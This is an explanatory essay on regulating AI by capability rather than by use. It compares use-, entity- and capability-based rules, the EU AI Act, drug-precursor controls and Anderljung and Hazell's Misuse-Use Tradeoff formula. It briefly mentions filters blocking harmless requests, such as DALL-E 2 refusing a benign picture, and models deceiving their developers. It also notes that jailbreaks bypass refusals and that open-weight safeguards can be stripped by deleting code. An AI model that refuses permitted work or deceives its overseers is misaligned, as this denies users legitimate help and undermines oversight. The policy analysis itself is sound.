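# Capability-based regulation of AI: restricting access to dangerous models rather than regulating their uses

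## What does it mean to regulate what an AI model can do, rather than how it is used?

Capability-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) limits who may build, obtain or run an AI model because of what someone could make it do. It applies even if nobody has yet used the model to cause harm, and regardless of what prospective users intend. Most law about harmful tools instead regulates how people use them. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether the fraudster writes the letters himself or has a chatbot write them, and the law does not restrict the chatbot. Long-standing exceptions mostly cover things that can kill many people. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) mentions the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restrict access to prohibited chemicals and their precursors before anyone has used them to cause harm. Whether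 any AI model should be treated similarly is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without a few terms that participants often use loosely.

### Models, weights and applications

A developer trains a model by fitting a very large mathematical function to data. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most users never have the weights. They type into a website, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. Businesses do the same through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Other firms use these services to build applications, such as a code reviewer or a program that ranks job applicants. Each application adds its own interface and instructions, and often other software, and a single model can support thousands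 of applications.

European law makes much the same distinction. Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, the European Union's main statute on the subject, a model becomes an "AI system" only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The recital also lists ways to place a model on the market, including through an API or as a direct download, and the developer's choice strongly affects how much control it keeps. The developer of a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the developer's or a partner's service, can refuse some requests, drop a customer, or shut off access entirely. If the developer instead releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, it can do none of this to copies that people already have. Developers do ship safeguards with open models, but these can be easy to remove. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety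 filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

A capability is something that people can get a model to do, whether or not anyone does it. This can include things developers have trained the model to refuse, because users find ways around refusals ("jailbreaks"). A model that declines to write an attack program may therefore still be able to write one. A capability does not cause harm by itself. If a model can design toxins, someone still needs the ingredients and the means to make and spread them before anyone is hurt.

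Nearly all the capabilities at issue are dual-use, meaning they can serve both harmful and beneficial ends, and this causes most of the difficulty in regulating them. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They admit that misuse is a political concept because it depends on a judgement about what counts as harmful, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise. The definition also excludes cases where a model deceives its developers or users without anyone intending harm. Many proposals for regulating advanced models are meant to address that risk as well, so their supporters are sometimes arguing about deception by models while their critics are arguing about misuse.

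Proliferation, a term from arms control, is the spread of a capability to more actors. It can happen when a developer releases a model, when a thief takes the weights, when a rival copies the model, or when another developer independently trains one that is just as capable. A rule that binds only one developer doesn't stop others from training their own.

### One request under three kinds of rule

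A user who asks a model to find the flaws in a program's source code might be a maintainer who wants to repair the program or an attacker who wants to break into it, and both might use the same words. According to the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a US order in June 2026 against two of the company's models arose from a prompt that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws.

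A use-based rule applies to what someone does with a model. Using a model to find a software flaw is not an offence, but computer-crime statutes punish anyone who exploits the flaw to break into another person's computer, however they learned of it. Use-based rules can also apply earlier, to whole categories of activity. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to things like banking, insurance or employment. Searching code for errors does not seem to fall into that category. A software maintainer and an attacker could therefore both get the model to find the flaw, and the law would apply once the attacker exploited it.

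An entity-based rule applies to companies that develop models, based on their size or activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. (A "frontier" model is one of the most capable of its time.) They point out that American law approves drugs one at a time but regulates financial institutions largely as firms, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. An entity-based rule would not address the request to find flaws separately. The company that runs the model might have to vet its staff, protect its technical secrets from theft and have a procedure for judging what its models could do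 in the wrong hands. A smaller firm whose model was equally good at finding flaws would have none of these duties.

A capability-based rule depends on how good the model is at finding flaws. The developer or a government laboratory has to test this, and if the result passes a set threshold, the rule limits the model for both the maintainer and the burglar before either has used it. The maintainer may have to prove who she is and explain what she is working on, use a version that declines the task, or do without the model. A defender of the rule has to explain why she should accept this when she has done nothing wrong.

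These categories can overlap, because a rule's trigger and its requirements can be of different kinds. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law covering only large companies could still include requirements about the properties of their models. For example, a statute could use a company's spending to determine whether it must test a model, and the test result to determine whether the model may be released. The first step would be entity-based and the second capability-based, so either label would be misleading for the whole statute.

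Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast their approach with "model-based" regulation, a broader term than capability-based regulation because it covers any rule triggered by a property of the model. Their main example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, relied on the amount of computing used in training. Training compute is a proxy for capability, and a model can be capable without much of it. Some objections to "model-based" rules are objections to this proxy rather than to regulating capability.

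### Degrees of restriction

Restricting a model usually means something milder than banning it. Under the mildest restrictions, the developer may release the model but must first test it, make it worse at certain tasks, or add filters. Before training its image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the data so that the model would be poor at producing them. Filters act later, when someone uses the service. They check the request for sensitive words, or use a second program to classify the output and block what it should not show. Filters can also block harmless requests. Anderljung and Hazell report that, at the time they wrote, DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

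Vetted access goes further by opening the model, or one function of it, only to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, much as banks must know their customers. A provider can also offer the same underlying capability at two levels. ABC News, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as a limited version of a more advanced model, Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable widely but tightly limited access to Mythos because of cybersecurity fears. A statute could require the same arrangement, though none did in this case.

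A ban on publishing a model's weights stops the public from downloading the model but still lets them use it through a service. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, Anderljung and Hazell point out that nobody can undo the release of an open model, even if severe harms start to appear, and that users can strip out its safeguards or train removed abilities back in. They therefore think developers should sometimes voluntarily withhold the weights of high-risk systems, and that governments may wish to require this when the stakes are high enough. Such a ban barely affects a company that sells access and never meant to publish, but it is close to a prohibition for one whose whole approach is to publish.

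Stricter options are refusing to release a model in any form and, at the extreme, banning its training. Anderljung and Hazell think that not developing a system is the right decision in some cases, such as when its purpose is to cause harm. For dual-use systems, they say only that this may become wise if unplanned dangerous capabilities become a severe enough problem. Governments can also restrict the ingredients of AI, as the United States did in October 2022 when it limited exports of AI chips to China. Such controls limit what people can build without anyone having to examine a particular model, which also makes them blunt.

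This order is rough, because how severe a restriction is depends on whom it affects. An ordinary programmer loses more when a closed model is limited to vetted users than when publishing its weights is banned, though the ban sounds harsher. People arguing about whether "restriction" is justified also misunderstand each other when one side means filters and the other means a ban on training.

### Both kinds of rule in one law

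The EU's AI Act combines use-based and capability-based rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The Act prohibits some practices outright, such as social scoring, and classes other uses as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. The full list, in *Annex III*, also covers policing, border control, education and the courts, and it classifies systems by what they are "intended to be used" for. It does not list finding flaws in software as a use in its own right.

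The rules on models cover "general-purpose" ones, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model counts as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used a large amount of computing. Evaluation with suitable tools and benchmarks can also establish that it has them, and the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk. *Article 55* then requires the provider to evaluate the model (including by staging attacks on it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it from intruders.

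In the terms used above, these are mostly conditions, the mild end of the range. But the European Commission's *Article 93* goes further. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Under the EU AI Act, a firm does not fall under the high-risk list merely because it offers a flaw-finding tool. If the tool runs on a model with systemic risk, though, the model's developer has duties, which include considering the model's cyber capability. The law firm BCLP's summary of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists offensive cyber capability among the sources of systemic risk. If another firm uses the same model to sort job applicants, the rules on high-risk uses apply to that use, and the rules on the model still apply. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025,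 with enforcement from August 2026, while the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III will apply only from 2 December 2027.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. A model that matched them would qualify even if they were all harmless, while a narrow model that only designed toxins would fall outside the chapter because it is not general-purpose. The Act therefore selects models by general ability and relies on the evaluation duties to determine whether they are dangerous. A rule based on a named capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, would cover a different set of models.

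### A short history

The idea began with a choice by OpenAI, which announced a language model, GPT-2, in February 2019 but published only a small version of it, citing fears of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access" as a general method, in which developers let people use a model through a controlled service without handing over the weights. In September 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, included licensing in their outline for a federal AI law. According to Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The requirement therefore had both a capability trigger and a use trigger. The outline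 also called for export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. On 12 June 2026 the US government moved from proposals to an order against models already in use. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By August the advocacy group ARI (2026) was saying that the administration regularly prevented the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified, and that three states had their own frontier safety statutes.

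## Why restrict the model itself when the harm comes from how it is used?

Police and courts mostly deal with people who hurt others after they have done it. Anderljung and Hazell think this is a sensible default, even though they favour some limits on capability. A court that examines a fraud can see what the model wrote, who received it and what the sender did next. A regulator who limited the model months earlier knew none of this, so the limit was bound to catch honest users too. Anyone who wants to act that early has to explain why waiting is not good enough, and the usual explanation combines four premises:

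1. Some harms are so large that nobody could compensate the victims.
2. Some offenders do not fear punishment, or expect that nobody will trace them.
3. Against some attacks, defences at the point of harm do not exist or take too long to build.
4. One developer is easier to supervise than millions of users.

Much of this argument predates AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared making people pay for accidents they cause with imposing safety rules beforehand. Shavell thought the choice should depend on whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run. Liability is even less suited to misuse than to accidents, because the person responsible may intend the harm.

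### Do the premises hold?

Someone who releases a pathogen will never be able to pay for the deaths, but the developer whose model helped may have plenty of money, and a legislature could make it liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that inability to pay is less of a problem for AI companies than the standard theory implies. Most of the leading ones have assets that make $20 billion look fairly small, and the paper suggests that Sam Altman or Elon Musk probably wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold that much cash in case of a major accident. But at an assumed $10 million per death, $20 billion covers 2,000 deaths, which is small next to the harms that worry supporters of capability limits.

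The paper's greater concern is competition. Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers meet every day, such as invented facts, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins them few customers, and a start-up that is quickly spending its investors' money has more immediate problems. As evidence of neglect, the paper cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model. It suggests compulsory insurance, with insurers enforcing minimum precautions. So the size of the harm is a good reason to act beforehand, but a government could do that without limiting anyone's access to a model.

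Deterrence fails with only a few people. Threats of retaliation do not work on suicide terrorists, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, so if such people obtain a dangerous capability, somebody has to be able to stop the attack itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about the same people in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he imagines advances in do-it-yourself biology that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. He calls those who might do so the "apocalyptic residual" and defines them as people who would destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves" (quoted in *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, an online summary of his argument).

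Most fraudsters are not like this, because they want to be around to spend the money. The criminal law can also act before anyone gets hurt. Anderljung and Hazell note that prosecutors can charge even an incompetent assassin with attempted murder. Every crime has some offenders whom the threat of punishment doesn't deter, and societies normally tolerate that. Such offenders are a reason to restrict everyone's tools only if one of them could do enormous damage, so this premise depends on the one about large harms.

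Whether defences exist depends heavily on the type of attack. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-developed case that defences usually exist, in two Knight First Amendment Institute papers, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A would-be bioterrorist with good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skills, and governments can intervene at each step, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. In computer security, automated tools have for years been better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone can download these tools, but they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

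Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that these defences are already in place. Their 2026 essay recalls that when the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and they call governments' record on building resilience "underwhelming". A supporter of capability limits could agree and argue that a hospital needs protection until its defences are in place. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

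Developers are easier to supervise than users because there are far fewer of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms developing frontier AI in the United States, while a popular model has millions of users. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, said that nobody can count all the applications of a tool like ChatGPT, and compared regulating them one by one to a losing game of whac-a-mole. However, developers are few because training a frontier model is expensive, and that may change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes keeping the number small by law. Only developers who accepted oversight could train potentially risky systems, and governments could make access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part. Limiting the number of developers would then be a policy goal,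 which would benefit the incumbents.

The premises are much stronger together than separately. Together, they describe an attacker who is indifferent to punishment and who, with help that only a few companies can supply, could kill a very large number of people in a way nobody is ready to defend against. Making a pandemic virus with a model's help fits this description well, provided the help makes a real difference to the attacker, but AI-written fraud fits it badly.

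### Nuclear materials and chemical precursors

Governments already restrict access to some dangerous things before anyone misuses them. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Anderljung and Hazell explain that an attack is hard to stop, that missile defences may make confrontation more likely, and that states would rather not rely on threats of retaliation, which could escalate. States therefore try to limit who can get the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts ingredients. It treats certain chemicals used in the final stage of production as chemical weapons if someone holds them for a prohibited purpose, even if that person has not yet made a finished weapon.

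Nuclear weapons are a poor model for restricting AI, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, while the main techniques for building AI systems are public knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that even with materials this hard to make, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They expect a similar regime for AI to erode constantly, because rival states can match frontier capabilities within months.

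Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium, which is why proposals for an AI version of the nuclear treaty tend to rely on them. But training a model takes far more chips than running a finished copy. Restricting models would also make people give up more than restricting enriched uranium does, because hardly anyone needs uranium for daily work, while a capable model is useful to almost everyone with a computer.

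Chemicals used to make illegal drugs are a better comparison, because most of their buyers are legitimate and researchers have measured the effects of restricting them. Ephedrine, for example, is used to make both ordinary medicines and methamphetamine. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies covering 37 such interventions and classed 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective. The effects of the successful ones lasted from a few months to seven years. The others failed mainly because the rules covered chemicals that producers did not use, the rules affected only small operations, or suppliers found new sources and routes.

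Controls on methamphetamine ingredients have worked to different degrees. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of the drug's precursors. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that methamphetamine's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. It found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, and the effect on the market was largely temporary. Individual states later restricted sales of over-the-counter medicines containing the same ingredients. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) found that this cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. Drug use did not necessarily fall as well, since larger producers can make up the difference when small laboratories close.

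These figures do not predict how well restrictions on AI would work. Of the 26 studies in the review, 23 concerned methamphetamine and 20 came from the United States, and seven had a high risk that some unrelated change had affected the result. Still, the controls had measurable effects in 14 cases, some of which lasted for years. This is evidence against the claim that controlling a dual-use good is pointless because criminals will always find another way. But more than half of the controls did not work, so chemical controls are not the clear success that some people cite them as.

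Model weights differ from ephedrine mainly in that they are not used up. A drug producer has to buy more ephedrine for each batch, which gives the authorities a new chance to intervene every time. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them indefinitely and pass on perfect copies for free. A closed model is more like the chemical supply, because its users depend on a provider who can refuse them at any time. The precedent therefore supports restricting access to closed models much better than it supports trying to recover weights that are already public.

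### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument is that context decides whether a capability is harmful, and the model often lacks that context. They give the example of a phishing attack, in which an attacker collects personal details from social media, picks an employee of a large company, has a model write an email persuading the employee to give away a password, and then uses the password. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which a marketing department might also send. A developer who blocks such requests to stop the attacker would also take a useful tool away from marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, safer operating systems and staff training.

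This argument is convincing for phishing. Even Anderljung and Hazell, who defend some capability limits, say that preventing a model from writing such messages would be technically difficult and could noticeably interfere with good uses. The argument is less convincing when someone asks for a chemical deadlier than known nerve agents. Few people have a good reason to want one, and those who do, such as researchers working on antidotes, could apply for approval. The company that runs a model can find out things about a user that a single request doesn't reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to this, because they warn that giving AI systems extensive access to users' personal information creates new security and privacy risks.

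Pre-release tests have a similar weakness. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that to certify a system as safe, a regulator would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. It favors continuous evaluation of AI in real use. But a capability-based rule does not require a regulator to certify that a model is completely safe. A laboratory can test whether a model helps with making nerve agents without predicting everything else it might do. The objection still has some force, because a capability that seems limited in the test may become more dangerous once someone connects the model to better software.

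Opponents of model rules also point to the enormous number of good uses. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), says that a model's creator cannot prevent every harmful use, just as the developer of a web browser or calculator cannot. If the law makes creators liable anyway, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to build such tools. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm a16z, makes the same point by arguing that the law punishes a person who hits someone with a hammer, not the hammer's manufacturer. a16z invests in AI companies and so has a stake in the outcome.

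The law leaves hammers unrestricted because one person with a hammer can do limited damage and others can usually stop him, but it restricts nerve-agent precursors. Whether a given model is more like a hammer or a precursor depends on what it can do, so the hammer comparison begs the question and can't settle whether capability should matter.

The generality of AI also doesn't clearly favour use-based rules, because a legislature that regulates uses has to specify which ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how this went wrong in a Texas bill, HB 1709. They think an employer might have needed one of the bill's risk plans just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A narrow rule on a few dangerous models would not apply to that employer.

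The stronger case for regulating uses, made in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), is that rules should follow a system's function and consequences. Rules based on technical proxies, such as the number of parameters, miss systems that reach the same harmful result by other means and catch harmless ones. But a rule based on a model's tested ability at a specified dangerous task tracks consequences more closely than a parameter count does, so this objection weakens as testing improves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, treats rules on how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models as complementing point-of-use rules and covering some of their shortcomings.

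The hardest objection to answer is that digital files are easy to copy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect criminals to ignore licensing rules, and they think monitoring data centres will become impractical as training gets cheaper. They also warn that a society that relies on keeping capabilities scarce will neglect its other defences and be badly exposed when someone leaks a model's weights. The US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

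Supporters of capability limits can reply that copying makes early action more valuable. Regulators have no good opportunity to act on an open model after its release, so a limit can work only if it applies before then. Copying is also a smaller problem while the weights stay secret. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act includes a security duty because a thief who has the weights can bypass later safeguards. Neither reply helps once an independent developer has trained and published an equally capable model. By then the limit has at most delayed access to the capability, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders did with the time.

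Some opponents would object even to a limit that worked. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think predictions of AI catastrophe are such beliefs. In their 2026 essay, they set a higher bar for interventions that rest on anticipated harm, burden people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. An emergency order against a model could do all three. A statute with capability thresholds would go through a legislature, but it would still rest on anticipated harm and burden users who had done nothing wrong.

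Restricting models also raises a free-speech question in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) looks at rules under which developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights or offer it through an API. It concludes that even if the First Amendment protects language models, an approval process would give developers who felt wronged enough procedural safeguards. Even if they are lawful, such rules will still seem unjustified to someone who rejects the predictions of catastrophe.

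### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with much of the criticism of both approaches, so they would apply the rules to large developers as organisations. They object to the compute thresholds in laws on models, and also to triggering rules by dangerous capabilities directly. They argue that researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that one purpose of regulation should be to find out. A law that applies only after somebody has shown a model to be dangerous comes too late for that. It also gives developers a reason to run fewer tests or keep quiet about them, because a bad result would bring heavy legal duties. The public currently depends on those developers for much of what it knows about their models.

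They also describe dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might have one model that can carry out long projects on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker one that has this knowledge but can't do much with it. Both might pass their tests, though a person who combined them could do serious harm. In another example, a foreign adversary steals the method for building a powerful model without taking any model. A rule about models would not cover this theft, but a supervisor who inspects the company's security might prevent it.

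Supervising the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define when an update becomes one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, whatever it calls its products. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that an unclear line between a model and the system built around it may lead the law to place duties on the wrong company, duplicate them or leave gaps in enforcement.

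The policy writer Anton Leicht reaches a similar position for different reasons in *AI Is Not A Product*. He argues that the usual product rules cover only whether a particular harm is acceptable, with no way to weigh it against benefits elsewhere. A model that tutors children well may use the same general knowledge to help a criminal. Product rules also take effect when a company sells something, so they don't cover risky models that a developer uses only internally. Leicht would rather regulate the developers and the inputs to AI, and he accepts that this means tolerating some preventable scams and other crimes.

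The obvious gap in Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that it misses small firms with dangerous models. Under their sample wording, a company that spent $900 million a year on frontier AI would be exempt, however good its model was at designing pathogens. A company that split itself into several firms to get under the limit would be easier to deal with, because courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely among models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. They think strict rules on the possession and use of powerful models are conceivable, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between states. They have more confidence in heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to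 attack.

That is a serious weakness if the main worry is misuse. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one, and a smaller developer may be able to produce that a year or two after the leaders. The proposal is much better suited to dangers that arise inside the leading companies, such as stolen secrets, sabotage by staff, or models that deceive the people training them.

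### Which rule for which harm

Use-based rules suit harms that are common, that courts can trace to somebody, and that depend on the setting. For example, the same model may bias hiring at one company but not at another, and the employer is the one who can check. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, would keep laws against discrimination, surveillance and data misuse separate from laws on frontier models, which deal with events like mass deaths or billion-dollar damage. She argues that the frontier category becomes a catch-all if legislators put everything into it. Fraud also belongs under use-based rules, even though many fraudsters escape, because banks and email providers can block much of it and money can usually repair each victim's loss.

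Capability-based rules are best kept for the few cases where all four premises hold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that classifying developers by their models' scores on tests of particular dual-use capabilities may be appropriate if lawmakers want to discourage misuse of those capabilities. Biological and chemical weapons are the strongest candidates. Finding software flaws is a harder case, because the damage can be very large but defenders need the same capability to repair their systems, and restricting it might hurt defenders more than attackers. Weighing those two effects means estimating what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

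A government can combine all three approaches. Company size could trigger tests and the test results could trigger limits, as in the two-step statute described earlier, while prosecutors dealt with people who misused whatever remained available. This would reduce the incentive that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a company could no longer avoid its duties by not testing its models. It could still test them half-heartedly, so someone outside the company would have to check the tests. California's SB 53 already mixes triggers to some extent. It defines frontier models by training compute, but according to Maldonado, its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

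A combined approach that first selects companies by size would still miss small, specialized firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility that rules meant for frontier AI should also cover particularly dangerous narrow systems. A firm that makes only biological design software could then have to test for a list of dangerous capabilities, regardless of what it spends. The list would have to be short, because testing would burden small companies, many of which do useful medical research. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help in the same cases, and would also work against attackers who used no AI.

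## When is a restriction on capability warranted?

Even if a few models may be dangerous enough to restrict, policymakers still need a way to tell a sensible restriction from a bad one. Anderljung and Hazell proposed a method in a 2023 paper, and a journal version followed in 2025 with Moritz von Knebel as a third author. The method starts with the points at which society could interrupt a misuse and ends with a formula that compares the harm a restriction prevents with the beneficial use it blocks.

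### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell split a misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain: somebody gets the capability to do harm, the harm happens, and society responds. One of their examples is pornographic deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. A company can design its image generator not to produce sexual images, and keep the weights private so that users can't undo this. If somebody makes such an image anyway, social media companies can look for it and stop it from spreading. Afterwards the company can close the account of the person responsible, and a court may be able to punish them.

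The response to one misuse can also help prevent the next. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them that they were machine-generated. Partly because of this, the US government's website for public comments now has a test to keep out automated submissions. Similarly, American law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to spend money on stopping fraud.

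Anderljung and Hazell prefer to act at the later stages where possible, because restrictions on capability tend to affect whole classes of use. For example, a model that refuses to write anything about violence hinders novelists as well as people composing threats. Some early restrictions are much narrower, though. Manufacturers sell drones with preprogrammed virtual boundaries, and a drone that crosses one warns its owner and hovers in place.

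An early restriction has no built-in advantage at preventing harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model some attacks as a series of phases that must all succeed, so the chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances for each phase. Halving the chance of any one phase halves the total, whether that phase is getting advice from a model or getting past a hospital's defences. But some phases can be completed in more than one way. For example, an attacker may be able to enter a network either by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw. If each method works half the time, independently of the other, at least one works 75 percent of the time. Making phishing impossible would reduce that only to 50 percent, preventing just a third of the break-ins.

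### Three conditions

Anderljung and Hazell think restricting capabilities makes most sense when other interventions are not enough, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted.

Whether other interventions are enough depends on how much harm would remain with them in place, but their effect can be hard to separate from that of restricting models. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if frontier models also had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and companies selling synthetic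 DNA had to screen their customers and orders. This is encouraging for people who want to restrict models, but DNA screening does not restrict them and may account for most of the reduction. If screening alone would have brought the risk down to 0.5 percent, the limits on models lowered it by only another 0.1 percentage points.

High harm can mean that a system does more harm than good, as Anderljung and Hazell believe of DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of people. Nothing is lost if a restriction makes such a system useless. High harm can also mean that the harm is very large in absolute terms, even if the benefits are larger. The benefits of software that designs medicines may far exceed the average harm from its misuse, but if someone could use it to design a chemical weapon, it is worth spending a lot on a restriction that doesn't impede medical research.

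Whether developers can restrict a harmful ability without losing useful ones depends on how closely they are tied. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, removing harmful material from training data may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. The update also gives strong coding as an example of a very valuable ability that people could misuse for cyberattacks. It is hard to see what training data a developer could remove to prevent such attacks while preserving the ability to code.

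A provider can sometimes target its restrictions better by monitoring an account over many requests, since a user who repeatedly produces suspicious material is more likely to be misusing the model than one who does so once. Anderljung and Hazell note that such measures often work best if few people know the details, just as speed cameras work best if drivers don't know where they are. But an honest user who loses access may never find out why, and outsiders cannot easily check how often this happens.

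It is not entirely clear whether all three conditions must hold. The 2023 paper's abstract joins them with "and". In their summary of the paper, Anderljung and Hazell say that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of the conditions hold, and in the 2025 abstract they say only that restrictions are warranted "in some circumstances" when they do. This matters for a model that could cause a catastrophe but that nobody knows how to restrict without hurting ordinary users. If all three conditions are necessary, the model stays available. The summary suggests that it could be restricted, because Anderljung and Hazell say there that even fairly blunt restrictions may be justified when the harm is severe. It is probably best to let strength in one condition make up for weakness in another, as the formula does.

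### The formula

The formula multiplies two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use, before any restriction. Each total is the number of cases multiplied by the average harm or value per case, and both should include side effects. For example, if academics lose access to frontier models, society loses some of its ability to scrutinise them. Preventing misuse can also have good side effects. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. With that much spam, far fewer people would find email worth using.

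The Targetedness Ratio compares what the restriction does to misuse with what it does to legitimate use. Suppose it catches a share *t* of misuses and a share *f* of legitimate uses. Catching a misuse may not prevent all of the harm, so let *m* be the fraction of harm it removes. A legitimate user may lose only part of the value, for instance if an identity check merely delays the work, so let *u* be the fraction lost. The Targetedness Ratio is then (*t* × *m*) ÷ (*f* × *u*). Multiplying by the Value Ratio gives:

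(number of misuses × average harm × *t* × *m*) ÷ (number of uses × average value × *f* × *u*)

The numerator is the harm averted and the denominator is the use value lost. A result above 1 means the harm averted exceeds the value lost. The restriction may still not be worthwhile, because it also costs money to run and may intrude on people's privacy or freedom. Anderljung and Hazell mention these drawbacks, but the formula has no term for them.

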